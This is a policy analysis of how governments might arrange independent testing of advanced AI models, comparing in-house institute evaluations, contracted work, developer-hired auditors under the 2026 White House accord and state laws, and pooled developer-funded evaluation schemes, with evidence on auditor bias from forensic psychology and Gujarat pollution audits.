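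The bigger difficulty is deciding how AI compares with the industries in the case studies. On a scale from 1 to 3 that averages all the industry and audit factors, nuclear cybersecurity scores 2.66, aviation 2.43 and credit ratings 1.5, while AI could score anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86. Someone who thinks AI's risks are modest could therefore accept all nine case studies and still want private firms to do most of the testing.

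The paper's argument about learning depends less on those scores. In aviation, healthcare and some kinds of cybersecurity, officials gained experience through continued access to companies' information. This helped them write more standardized guidelines, and over time private auditors took on more of the work. Testing inside government may therefore be a stage in a new field's development. AI testing still has few settled methods, so an institute that outsourced everything now might never learn enough to write good standards.

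Since 2024, governments have followed only some of this advice. The EU has made access to models compulsory, but Britain and the United States haven't. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-release tests and warn that its voluntary access has been under threat. The institute's purchases fit the recommended division of work fairly well, because suppliers write many of the questions while its own staff run the tests and judge the results.

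METR, a private organisation that Anthropic chose itself, has received some of the deepest access. Stein and colleagues would expect an auditor chosen by the company to be lenient in the hope of being chosen again. METR's harsh reviews are evidence against that prediction, but METR, unlike most such auditors, takes no fee.

### Sorting the tests

The 2025 Oxford memo by Thurnherr and colleagues adapts this framework to a narrower question, which is who should develop each evaluation. Robert Trager and Merlin Stein worked on both papers, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The memo compares four arrangements:

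- **The institute works alone.** It can use classified information and keep the test secret, but this is expensive and does nothing to help outside evaluators grow.
- **The institute works with contractors.** It gains specialist knowledge and can supervise the work closely, at the price of more coordination. Deloitte's contract to write chemistry and biology questions is an example.
- **Third parties work independently with grants.** Several groups can try experimental methods and repeat one another's work, but officials have less control over quality.
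- **The developer does the work.** It has the expertise and can do the job cheaply, but it has an interest in a favourable result.

Thurnherr and colleagues say they give nine criteria for choosing between these options, but they list eight, four about the risk and four about the method. The table applies them to two cases. One comes from their memo and is a test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons. The last column extends the criteria to a case the memo doesn't cover, a public test of whether a chatbot can change people's political opinions.

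| Criterion | Biological weapons test | Persuasion test |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | Rare, with valuable experts in government | Common among social scientists |
| Secrecy | May need classified information | Needs none |
| Urgency | High if models are improving and no good test exists | Higher before an election |
| Incentive to prevent the harm | Vital, because a mistake could cost many lives | Important, but politicians also have a stake |
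| Access to the model | Deep, with safeguards removed | Mostly the public product |
| Cost | Weeks of specialists' time | Mainly payments to participants |
| Knowledge of the method | Getting hidden abilities out of a model | Designing randomised experiments |
| Ease of checking the test | Low, because few people can see it | High, because others can repeat it |

The first step in sorting is to find out who can develop the test. The biological test requires secrets and deep access, which rules out most universities and evaluators. Some private staff have security clearances, but the most sensitive material can't leave government. So only the institute and other public bodies could develop this test, perhaps with a few cleared contractors.

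The second step is to choose the most suitable of the capable candidates. Officials consider who would be fastest, who is independent enough given the seriousness of the risk, and whether they themselves could detect a faulty test from someone with a conflict of interest. A public body does well on independence, and officials would struggle to check a secret test designed by a developer, so Thurnherr and colleagues would keep such tests inside government. But the British institute needs the developer's agreement to get deep access to a closed model, so it can't pass the first step on its own.

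Many more organisations could develop the persuasion test. A university could recruit participants, ask their opinions, assign some at random to talk to the chatbot, and ask everyone again afterwards. The developer could do this too, but would probably prefer to find that its product isn't manipulative. A government may also have views about which political messages should persuade people. Grants to several independent groups therefore seem best, since the groups can check each other's results.

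Britain's AI Security Institute ran a large persuasion study itself and published it in the journal *Science*, where other researchers could examine the methods. The procedure shows that the institute could have bought the study from an outside evaluator, though running it in-house wasn't necessarily a mistake. The institute wouldn't have had that choice with a test based on classified information.

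The procedure gives the criteria no weights, so two officials could follow it carefully and disagree. It also deals mainly with developing a test, though running one may need more secrecy. For example, outside biologists can write harmless questions about laboratory troubleshooting, but a list of the questions a new model answered well might interest an attacker. Thurnherr and colleagues recognise that developing, running and interpreting a test often overlap.

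They also warn against exaggerating the need for security clearances, because much of the work on biological risks uses no classified information. The part that has to stay inside government may be quite small.

### What an institute gains by doing the work itself

Secrecy is the strongest reason to keep a test inside government. The AI Security Institute explains that working out how a model could contribute to an attack often requires highly sensitive information about attack methods and the people who might use them. Without that information, an outside evaluator may spend weeks testing a method that no competent attacker would use.

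Institutes also keep the skills their staff acquire. Someone who has spent a month trying to get a model to reveal an ability knows which tricks worked and which results looked suspicious. A contractor's final report will include only some of this. Private firms may also withhold what they learn, and Stein and colleagues cite oil companies' research on climate change as an example. The British institute has shared some of its knowledge by publishing Inspect, its software for running evaluations, which non-profits in many countries now use.

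Speed is a more mixed benefit. The British institute plans its tests in tiers, starting with quick automated ones and moving on to experts and human studies if the first results are worrying or surprising. Its own staff can move to the next tier in an afternoon, while a contractor may need a new order. But governments can be slow to build a team in a new field, because they are cautious with public money and have rigid procedures, so hiring an outside group that already has the skills may be quicker than recruiting.

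Developers may also trust an institute more with an unreleased model, since it doesn't sell services to their rivals. But Leicht expected developers' staff to be warier of officials than of evaluators they already knew. Both could be true, since a developer might trust officials to keep its secrets and still worry that they will use what they learn to regulate it.

### What it loses

Governments pay less than AI companies. Stein and colleagues put the typical American salary for a deep-learning engineer at $150,000 to $182,000 in 2024, and the leading developers can offer far more. The British institute has recruited leading technical people despite the lower pay, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, so pay isn't a decisive objection, at least for an institute with money and a good reputation.

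Even a well-staffed institute can't employ an expert in everything. It might need a virologist for three weeks, then someone who knows how power stations control their turbines, then a speaker of Kiswahili. Permanent hires in all these fields would often have little to do, but an institute that relies on its existing staff will tend to run the tests they already know how to run.

The most serious drawback is that outsiders can't easily check the institute's methods. Suppose its staff write a biological test, run it in secret and report that a model poses little danger. If they gave the model badly worded instructions, the score will be too low, and they are the people most likely to notice their own mistake. The developer might notice, but has no reason to complain about a result that helps it. An outside supplier can make the same mistake, but the institute could then catch it.

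Joint tests with other governments help, as do outside reviews like the one the British institute commissioned from SaferAI. An institute could also have a second team with security clearance investigate the same question about the same model, without seeing the first team's test. That would nearly double the cost, so it makes sense only for the most serious risks.

### The intelligent customer

In nuclear safety, a public body or company that buys specialist work without losing control of it is called an "intelligent customer". It knows when it needs outside work, specifies the work, sets the standard, supervises the contractor, and can judge the result. According to Human Factors 101's *The “Intelligent Customer”*, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) developed the idea for dangerous industries, and it gained international acceptance.

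ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024) is a guide for inspectors of companies that run nuclear sites, so the buyers it describes are the regulated companies. According to the guide, decisions about contractors contributed directly to several accidents and near misses, including the explosions at the Buncefield oil depot in 2005 and on Deepwater Horizon in 2010. ONR expects a company to keep enough competent staff to understand its plant and challenge a contractor's analysis, though they don't need to be able to carry out the detailed analysis themselves.

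International guidance applies the same principle to regulators, whose position is closer to an AI institute's. In a 2018 safety guide, the International Atomic Energy Agency accepts that a nuclear regulator may need outside experts to meet an unexpected demand, give a second opinion, or do complex work that comes up too rarely to justify permanent staff. The regulator must still know enough to identify the problem, decide whether to seek help, supervise the experts, and evaluate their advice.

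The IAEA also says that, during the contract, officials should supervise the work without pushing the experts towards a particular answer. They should approve and oversee the experts' dealings with the regulated company, so that nobody mistakes a contractor's remark for an official demand, and record how they handled disagreements between professionals. The regulator is fully responsible for the decision, whatever the experts recommend.

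An institute might pay a firm to test whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, and the firm might report that the model failed 95 of 100 tasks. An intelligent customer would ask how many attempts the model had, which tools it could use, and whether its safeguards were on. It would read some of the failed attempts in full to check whether the model had nearly succeeded or the testing software had crashed. Then it would rerun ten of the tasks with its own set-up. If the model succeeded at six of them, the institute would have good reason to reject the report or demand more work.

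An institute without testing skills would have to ask the testing firm to judge its own work. The firm would probably also have told the institute which test to buy and how much to pay. The institute would then rely on its supplier instead of the developer. Buying tests therefore requires some in-house testing skill, which staff are unlikely to keep for long if they never run a test.

ONR expects each company to have a "make or buy" policy for deciding what to contract out. The company should consider how scarce a service is, how much specific knowledge the job requires, and whether it could replace the contractor. An AI institute might use a similar policy.

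| Work | Make or buy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the question and interpreting the answer | Make | The institute is responsible for the conclusion |
| Tests using classified information | Make | Few outsiders can see the material |
| Rerunning part of a supplier's test | Make | The institute needs its own check |
| Writing specialist chemistry questions | Buy, with staff review | The institute needs many experts for short periods |
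| Recruiting study participants | Buy | Firms already have large panels of volunteers |
| Reviewing the institute's methods | Buy | Staff can't independently check their own work |

Scarce expertise can be a reason either to buy evaluations or to develop them in-house. If only one firm can write good virology questions, an institute may have to hire it now, but ONR would want to see a plan for what happens if that firm closes or drops the contract. The institute could require the firm to train two of its staff, or keep full documentation so that another supplier could take over.

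### How many people this takes

Stein and colleagues conclude that a public body heavily involved in testing advanced AI in a country like the United States would need hundreds of staff. They based this partly on staff numbers at other regulators, scaled to the $25 billion they took as the size of the American generative AI industry in 2024. Scaling from medical device regulation gave an estimate of 100 to 200 people, and scaling from aviation gave 600 to 900. The estimate from nuclear cybersecurity was at least 1,250, even though the regulator had only about 40 people on this work, because the revenue used for scaling was so small. With this method, the estimate also rises whenever AI companies sell more, even if they release no more models.

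Their estimates for individual tests are more useful. If the risks prove serious, they expect four demanding kinds of test to occupy 10 to 100 people each for a month per model: expert red teaming, drawing out hidden abilities and tendencies, studying how people interact with the model, and assessing its wider effects on society. Together these would take 40 to 400 person-months per model, so an institute that tested six major models a year would need 20 to 200 people for these tests alone.

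An institute that bought most of its tests could manage with fewer staff. Suppose it covered five subjects, such as biology, cyberattacks, autonomy, safeguards and persuasion. ONR warns against relying on a single person for an important role, so the institute should have at least two experts in each subject, which makes ten. It might need another ten engineers to rerun tests and maintain the software, and five to ten people for contracts, security and management. The total is 25 to 30 people. This is only an illustration, but it suggests a competent buyer needs dozens of staff, not hundreds.

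The British institute has more than 100 technical staff, enough to run demanding tests on several models a year and still have people who can judge outside work. It may not be able to run every test on every important model, particularly if several developers release new ones in the same month.

The American centre, which ABC News describes as "tiny", has much less room. If each employee costs $250,000 a year including overheads, its $10 million budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing or contracts. It could probably be a capable buyer in two or three fields if it kept its experts. But the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. A body of several hundred people could replace three fairly easily, but in a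 centre this small those three might be the only ones able to tell a good biological test from a bad one.

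## The case for making developers pay under public rules

A government that can't afford a large institute could make developers pay for outside evaluations. The government would only set the rules on which models need testing, who may test them and who sees the results.

The main argument is that developers create the risk and profit from it, so they should pay to have it checked. Kalkar and colleagues prefer this to charging taxpayers or users, and they draw on Steven Shavell's 1983 economic analysis of safety regulation. A company that does something risky usually knows more about the danger than anyone else, but it may spend too little on studying or reducing it. Requiring the company to pay for outside checks makes them an ordinary cost of releasing a model.

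Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that fund the US Food and Drug Administration's review of their clinical trials, and the agency still decides whether each drug can be sold. This is a precedent only for charging industry, because the companies run the trials themselves.

Developers also have far more money than institutes. A proposal in Tech Policy Press would collect roughly $10 million to $50 million from each leading developer. Even the lower figure equals the American centre's whole annual budget. The payments would grow as developers spent more on AI, whereas an institute has to ask politicians for each budget increase.

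The strength of the case depends on how much choice the developer keeps over who evaluates its models. It could hire any evaluator it likes, choose one that meets public standards, or pay into a fund that chooses for it.

### When developers hire their own auditors

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that the accord expects of companies building the most advanced models:

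- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and after release
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that hears from the internal teams and the outside auditor.

The accord creates no legal duties, though its text mentions possible future laws. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as making self-regulation the official American response to a run of AI safety failures. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

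It had no deadlines until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the six companies. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. They also committed to minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have their board committees meet by then.

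As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract, even if the auditor doesn't start work for months. The order of the dates is also awkward, because a company can hire its auditor a month before settling the minimum standards for the controls the auditor will assess. Since these standards are internal, the company has a large say in how hard they are to meet.

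Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls, or agree to a scope that left out the main risks. Customers could still take a favourable report as an endorsement of the whole system.

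The article discloses that Desai is chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments. Its recommended remedies include minimum qualifications, independent quality review and, where appropriate, accreditation, all of which would probably give an established assessment firm an advantage over a small research group. But the objection doesn't depend on Desai's motives. The accord has one page of terms and one of signatures, which leaves little room for rules about conflicts of interest.

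The accord's advantage is speed. If the companies keep their word, all six will have an outside auditor about three months after signing, a year before any American law requires one. An evaluator that has spent a year inside a developer may also have useful advice for whoever writes the eventual law. But under the accord, a developer can replace an auditor it finds too strict, and nobody outside the company has the power to object.

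### When developers choose from qualified evaluators

Several American states and members of Congress are considering a stricter arrangement. A public authority would license or designate private evaluators, known as independent verification organisations (IVOs), and developers would hire one of them. The authority could revoke the approval of an IVO that did poor work.

A survey by Fathom, which sponsored California's IVO bill, found that 67% of Americans have a positive impression of the idea. This is weak evidence because Fathom sponsored the bill, but Kalkar and colleagues also cite a Quinnipiac University poll in which 86% favoured compulsory independent safety standards for developers, even if they slowed AI progress.

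The laws differ a great deal, and not all of them make anyone hire an evaluator.

| Measure | Status | Must developers undergo a check? | Who approves evaluators? | Role of the US institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Law | No | State Government Operations Agency | None specified |
| Connecticut pilot | Law | No | State Department of Consumer Protection | None specified |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Yes, every year from 2028 | Nobody | None in the audit |
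| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Yes, twice a year | Mainly the US institute | Licenses evaluators |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Bill in Congress | Yes, twice a year | US Department of Commerce | Develops evaluation methods and standards |

California's governor approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026. Under the text of the law reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state agency must publish its criteria and develop procedures for applying for and losing IVO designation by 1 January 2028. Kalkar and colleagues instead describe 2028 as the deadline for IVOs to obtain their designation. The law explicitly allows developers not to engage an IVO.

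It also allows an IVO to take money from the company it assesses, at "reasonable market rates", as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Each IVO must tell the agency every year about funding changes that bear on its independence. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so developers will have some influence over the criteria for judging the IVOs that assess them.

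Earlier versions of SB 813 gave developers a much stronger reason to take part. According to the history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), private bodies designated by the state's attorney general would have certified AI models. If someone sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but doesn't settle it.

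A certificate that protected a developer in court could have been very valuable, so the presumption would have created demand for evaluations without a direct order from the state. It would also have encouraged developers to look for the certifier most likely to approve them. The final law dropped the presumption and so avoids much of that danger, but few developers may hire an IVO at all.

Connecticut's scheme is smaller and has a different aim. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), an omnibus law that began as HB 5222, lets the Department of Consumer Protection approve up to five organisations. A policy institute will evaluate the pilot and make recommendations. The provisions replaced very similar ones in an earlier act. An official analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) describes those earlier provisions as a trial of outside checks on whether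 companies comply with state laws on AI and data privacy. The pilot may therefore produce more evidence about checking, say, a recruitment system than about testing whether a model can help to make a weapon.

Illinois is the only one of these three states that makes developers pay for a check. It was the first in the country to do so, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). SB 315, signed in July 2026, applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. Each company must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies.

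The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of advanced models. The developer must give the auditor access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, but can require it to read them on site and can restrict note-taking. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

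These are good terms, but they leave the developer with considerable power. Illinois has no licensing body, so the developer initially decides whether an auditor is competent. It makes that choice again every year, and the section on audits doesn't limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client. The evaluator with two large clients in the earlier example could accept the audit of Developer A and still rely on Developer A for a third of its income, provided a court didn't treat their other contracts as a "financial interest".

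The audit is also narrow. It examines whether the developer has complied with the law's main section, which requires the company to write a safety framework, follow it and publish certain information. The developer sets the thresholds in that framework, so an auditor could correctly report full compliance by a company that had set them too high. SB 315 doesn't require the auditor to test the model, although the developer's transparency report must say how far outside evaluators were involved in its risk assessments.

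Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the law. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Most developers would probably worry more about the bad publicity from breaking the law.

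Neither federal proposal is law. Kalkar and colleagues describe the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a June 2026 discussion draft, as a plan for audits every six months by IVOs that the American centre would license. The draft would override some state laws on AI and protect IVOs from lawsuits unless they engaged in wilful misconduct. That protection might attract new evaluators, since a small non-profit couldn't survive a large claim for damages, but it would also protect IVOs from lawsuits over carelessness.

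The bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, would make very large developers undergo an assessment every six months. The Department of Commerce would license the IVOs, and the American centre, also part of the department, would develop evaluation frameworks and standards. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its new term starts in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

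Under either federal proposal, the American centre would issue licences or set standards and wouldn't need to buy evaluations. That might suit a body with so little money, but it would still need experts to tell good evaluators from bad ones. Kalkar and colleagues also argue that whoever approves IVOs shouldn't carry out evaluations itself, because doing both would create a conflict of interest. If it were the main licenser, the American centre might have to judge the fitness of its own contractors, or of firms whose findings contradict its own.

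Licensing IVOs works only if someone checks their evaluations. Kalkar and colleagues propose that officials review some evaluations at random, along with the most consequential ones and any that attract a credible complaint. If the evidence didn't support a conclusion, the IVO would have to redo the analysis at its own expense, and repeated failures would stop it from getting new work. They also suggest slipping simulated cases into evaluators' routine work to test whether people who pass an exam are equally careful on an ordinary day.

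Such checks could keep incompetent firms out of the market and catch the worst cases of leniency, but they can't stop evaluators from wanting repeat business. If ten firms are licensed, a developer can still choose the most lenient, much as banks shopped for credit ratings before 2008, and this gives the other nine a reason to be lenient too. A licence therefore sets a minimum standard but gives an IVO little commercial reason to exceed it.

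### When developers pay into a fund

Kalkar and colleagues want to take the choice of IVO away from developers altogether. A law would make developers pay an "evaluation fee" in advance, and a fund administrator would choose and pay the IVO. The administrator would sit within the body that approves IVOs but have its own leadership, with no seats for developers or evaluators. A publicly accountable body would approve its budget and fees, and an outside auditor would check its accounts annually.

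One of their examples is a company that sells a school tutor built on a large developer's model. The company pays its fee, and approved IVOs with experience of both AI and education bid for the job by submitting evaluation plans. A committee whose members serve fixed terms rejects bids with inadequate methods, security, expertise or staff before it compares prices. If several good bidders remain, the committee can hold a competition or rotate the work among them, and a good record in past quality reviews counts in an IVO's favour.

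The company and the body that approves IVOs get the full report. The developer of the underlying model gets the IVO's findings on its part of the system, and schools and parents get a public statement of the result and its limits. The fund administrator receives no findings, so it can't reward evaluators for convenient answers, even unconsciously, when it assigns the next job.

The proposal borrows from several existing bodies, though none does everything that Kalkar and colleagues want. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) supervises the auditors of American public companies. It funds itself through compulsory fees on those companies and on broker-dealers, and can take legal action against any that don't pay. But the companies still hire and pay their own auditors, so the PCAOB is a good model for collecting money and inspecting auditors' work, but not for assigning auditors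 to clients.

"Skilled person" reviews in Britain come closer. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, can require a firm to pay for an independent expert to review its activities. Sometimes the firm appoints the expert and sometimes the FCA does. In the second case, the regulator chooses the examiner and the firm pays, which is the combination a pooled fund is meant to achieve.

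Kalkar and colleagues adapt the idea for disputes. If a company contested a finding, the fund administrator would ask a panel of one or more IVOs that had no part in the original evaluation to review it. The money would come from the fund's reserve, so the company wouldn't face an extra bill for each challenge. A government could also give its institute the FCA's power without creating a fund. The institute could then order a review after a serious incident, choose the evaluator and charge the developer. The law would have to define sufficient grounds for a review, since an institute could otherwise use repeated reviews to punish a company it disliked.

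The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, shows that industry can help fund research through an organisation that gives the research some protection. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the world's vehicle manufacturers fund the institute jointly. Two committees independent of the sponsors oversee and review the research, one for each task. However, the institute is a research body and doesn't decide whether a particular manufacturer's new engine is safe.

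### A voluntary fund and a compulsory levy

Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed a voluntary version in Tech Policy Press in July 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring developers together to start an AI Assessment Fund, which an independent non-profit would run. Donors could also contribute. The fund would select and pay the evaluators, and rotate them after a set period with one company. Evaluators would have a protected way to report interference, and the fund could penalise companies that retaliated.

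Their precedent is the German inspection associations known as TÜV. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. Boiler owners had a strong reason to join because an explosion would wreck their own premises and kill their own workers. But an AI developer may expect other people to suffer most of the harm from its model, so it has less reason to pay for strict inspection voluntarily.

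Koivula and Tlaie suggested that each developer contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they calculated as $10 million to $50 million for companies spending $19 billion to $100 billion. They compared this with what large American companies pay for financial audits. Kalkar and colleagues would consider both a company's size, on a sliding scale, and how much work its models create for evaluators.

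A simple levy shows how these two principles conflict. Suppose developers pay 0.02% of their first $10 billion of yearly AI capital spending and 0.05% of everything above that. Suppose too that an evaluation costs $5 million, which is near the middle of the range implied by Stein and colleagues' labour estimates if a month of an expert's time costs $25,000.

| Developer | AI capital spending | Levy | Models evaluated | Cost of evaluations |
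|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 billion | $47.0 million | 3 | $15 million |
| B | $40 billion | $17.0 million | 2 | $10 million |
| C | $10 billion | $2.0 million | 2 | $10 million |
| D | $2 billion | $0.4 million | 1 | $5 million |
| Total | $152 billion | $66.4 million | 8 | $40 million |

Developer D pays $400,000 towards an evaluation that costs $5 million, and its larger rivals cover the rest. Developer A would have grounds to complain, since it pays three times what its own evaluations cost. But if each company paid only for its own evaluations, Developer D's bill would rise to 0.25% of its capital spending, while Developer A's would fall to 0.015%. That could discourage new companies from entering the market, and Developer A might benefit from the reduced competition.

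The example also shows why a compulsory fund is safer than a voluntary one. Developer A supplies 71% of the money. If it left a voluntary fund after a harsh report, the fund would be left with $19.4 million, too little even for the other developers' five evaluations. The administrator would know this when it chose Developer A's next evaluator. Under a compulsory levy, Developer A could lobby for lower fees or fight them in court, but it couldn't simply stop paying.

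Capital spending is a questionable basis for the levy, because a developer that rents its computing from a cloud company may record very little capital spending. A levy based on revenue would be harder to avoid, and Illinois already uses revenue to decide which companies its law covers. But a young company can train a dangerous model before it has much revenue, so a fair levy would probably need a minimum fee for each model above a certain size.

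Kalkar and colleagues would divide the fund's money among five accounts. They don't propose percentages, so the sums below are only illustrative and are based on the $66.4 million from the example.

| Account | What it pays for | Illustrative sum |
|---|---|---|
| Core verification | The evaluations themselves | $40 million |
| Protected reserve | Repeat tests, investigations of incidents and disputed findings | $13 million |
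| Shared methods and new entrants | Training, reusable tests and grants that help new evaluators start | $7 million |
| Public reporting | Publishing combined findings from many evaluations | $1.4 million |
| Administration and oversight | Assigning work, security, audits and appeals | $5 million |

The protected reserve is the most valuable part of this design. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto its use, so a second team could repeat a suspicious test even if they objected. Without it, an institute has to find money for a repeat test in a budget that may already be committed. The account for new entrants would help with the shortage of evaluators, though its grants would take several years to produce experienced teams.

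### What still separates a fund from a public buyer

A compulsory pooled fund keeps the main advantage of public purchase because someone other than the developer selects the evaluator. A developer that receives a damaging report can't respond by hiring a more lenient firm the next year. It might still make the evaluator's work harder by limiting access, as it can when an institute pays.

The two arrangements differ in who decides what to test. An institute with a standing agreement with a supplier can order a test for a new kind of cyberattack the same week it hears of it. Kalkar and colleagues divide this authority. Legislators decide which systems need evaluation, a standards body sets minimum requirements, and the IVO proposes the questions and methods in its plan. No single official can then steer the evaluations towards a politically useful answer, but the fund will react more slowly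 to a danger that the rules don't mention.

Making developers pay under public rules also gives them more rules to lobby about. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which the government could act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk", such as an AI-enabled attack that could kill 50 or more people. They worry that such definitions will leave evaluators with little to say about more common harms. A public buyer can commission a study of chatbots' medical advice without a legislature first classifying the risk as catastrophic.

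A government can collect a levy only from companies under its jurisdiction, whereas institutes can test a foreign model with open weights, as they did with GLM-5.2. An American fund could set aside some of its income to test such models, but American developers would then pay to test models from competitors that contributed nothing.

Neither arrangement has completely secure funding. Ministers can quickly cut an institute's budget, while a levy raises less when the industry shrinks, possibly just as struggling developers are tempted to neglect safety. Kalkar and colleagues want the law to require enough reserves to cover the shortfall. They also admit that most of the bodies their system needs, including the fund administrator, don't exist yet, whereas institutes can already sign contracts.

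Leicht's worry about campaigning for laws that bring evaluators work applies more strongly to a compulsory fund than to public purchase, because a levy would guarantee evaluators an income by law. Some supporters of pooled funds already have a professional interest in such work: Kalkar and one co-author, Rumman Chowdhury, are affiliated with the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, and Tlaie was a fellow at SaferAI, which has since worked for two institutes. Their arguments may be sound, but a developer's lobbyist could easily find these connections. Institutes can buy evaluations without a law that makes developers order them, although evaluators can also lobby for bigger institute budgets.

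A government could avoid some of these drawbacks by collecting a levy and giving the money to its institute. The institute could still choose the question, and could use part of the money to test models from companies that don't pay. Britain would need a new statute for this, and Parliament could also use it to give the institute the legal right of access it currently lacks.

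## Whether the payer changes the finding

The arguments for Leicht's public buyers and for the pooled fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose both rest on the assumption that evaluators report differently when developers no longer hire them. The White House accord makes sense only if the difference is small, perhaps because evaluators want to protect their reputations. Researchers have tested the assumption in several other industries, and most of their results support it, but the effect ranges from very large to undetectable.

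### When softening a report pays

Suppose an evaluator has found something awkward about a developer's model and could play it down. A softer report makes the developer more likely to hire the evaluator again, but someone may later find out. If the evaluator cares only about money, softening pays when:

*rise in the chance of keeping the client × value of future work > chance of exposure × loss from exposure*

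If softening a finding raises the chance of keeping the client by 40 percentage points, and the future work is worth £2 million, the expected gain is 0.4 × £2 million, or £800,000. If the chance of exposure is 5% and exposure would cost £5 million in lost business, the expected loss is 0.05 × £5 million, or £250,000. The evaluator's expected net gain is therefore £550,000. To remove the financial incentive, the chance of exposure would have to rise to 16%, or the loss to £16 million.

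The table shows how the sums change with the client and the checks.

| Arrangement | Expected gain from softening | Expected loss | Does softening pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer hires the evaluator | 0.4 × £2 million = £800,000 | 0.05 × £5 million = £250,000 | Yes, by £550,000 |
| A third body assigns the work | 0 × £2 million = £0 | £250,000 | No |
| A third body assigns the work, but the developer can offer other contracts | 0.1 × £2 million = £200,000 | £250,000 | No, by £50,000 |
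| Developer hires the evaluator, and a second team repeats one test in five | £800,000 | 0.2 × £5 million = £1 million | No, by £200,000 |
| A government that wants good news hires the evaluator | 0.4 × £2 million = £800,000 | 0.02 × £5 million = £100,000 | Yes, by £700,000 |

When a third body assigns the work, the developer can't reward a soft report with another evaluation. It may still be able to offer the evaluator something else, such as consulting, and then honesty is only slightly more profitable than softening the report. Repeat tests can also make honesty more profitable, even when the developer is the client, provided that they reliably expose softened reports.

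If the government prefers a particular result, the original problem returns. The chance of exposure may even fall, as in the last row, because the officials who would check the report like its conclusion. If they wanted alarming news instead, the evaluator would gain by exaggerating.

The model treats bias as a calculation, but people can also lean towards a client without meaning to. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files. They led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The experts scored each offender's likely dangerousness on two widely used scales.

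Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores than those who thought they were working for the defence, by up to 0.85 standard deviations according to the abstract reproduced in *Adversarial Bias Among Forensic Psychologists* (2013). If the scores followed a bell curve, that gap would put the average prosecution score above about 80% of the defence scores. The experts may have hoped for more work, or may have sympathised with the side that hired them.

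This result probably applies to AI tests in which someone has to judge how dangerous an answer is, but it applies much less to capture-the-flag exercises, which don't require that judgement. Changing the client may also replace one bias with another, since an evaluator who thinks an institute is worried about a model might grade the model's answers more harshly.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

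The best experiment on auditors' incentives took place in Gujarat, a state in western India. In 1996 its High Court required factories likely to cause serious pollution to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. The factories chose and paid their auditors. The system had safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed a false report could lose its certification.

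*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors presumably did not take all the readings they reported.

Working with the state's pollution regulator, they ran a two-year trial with all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half the plants at random for a new system with four parts:

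- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, initially 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

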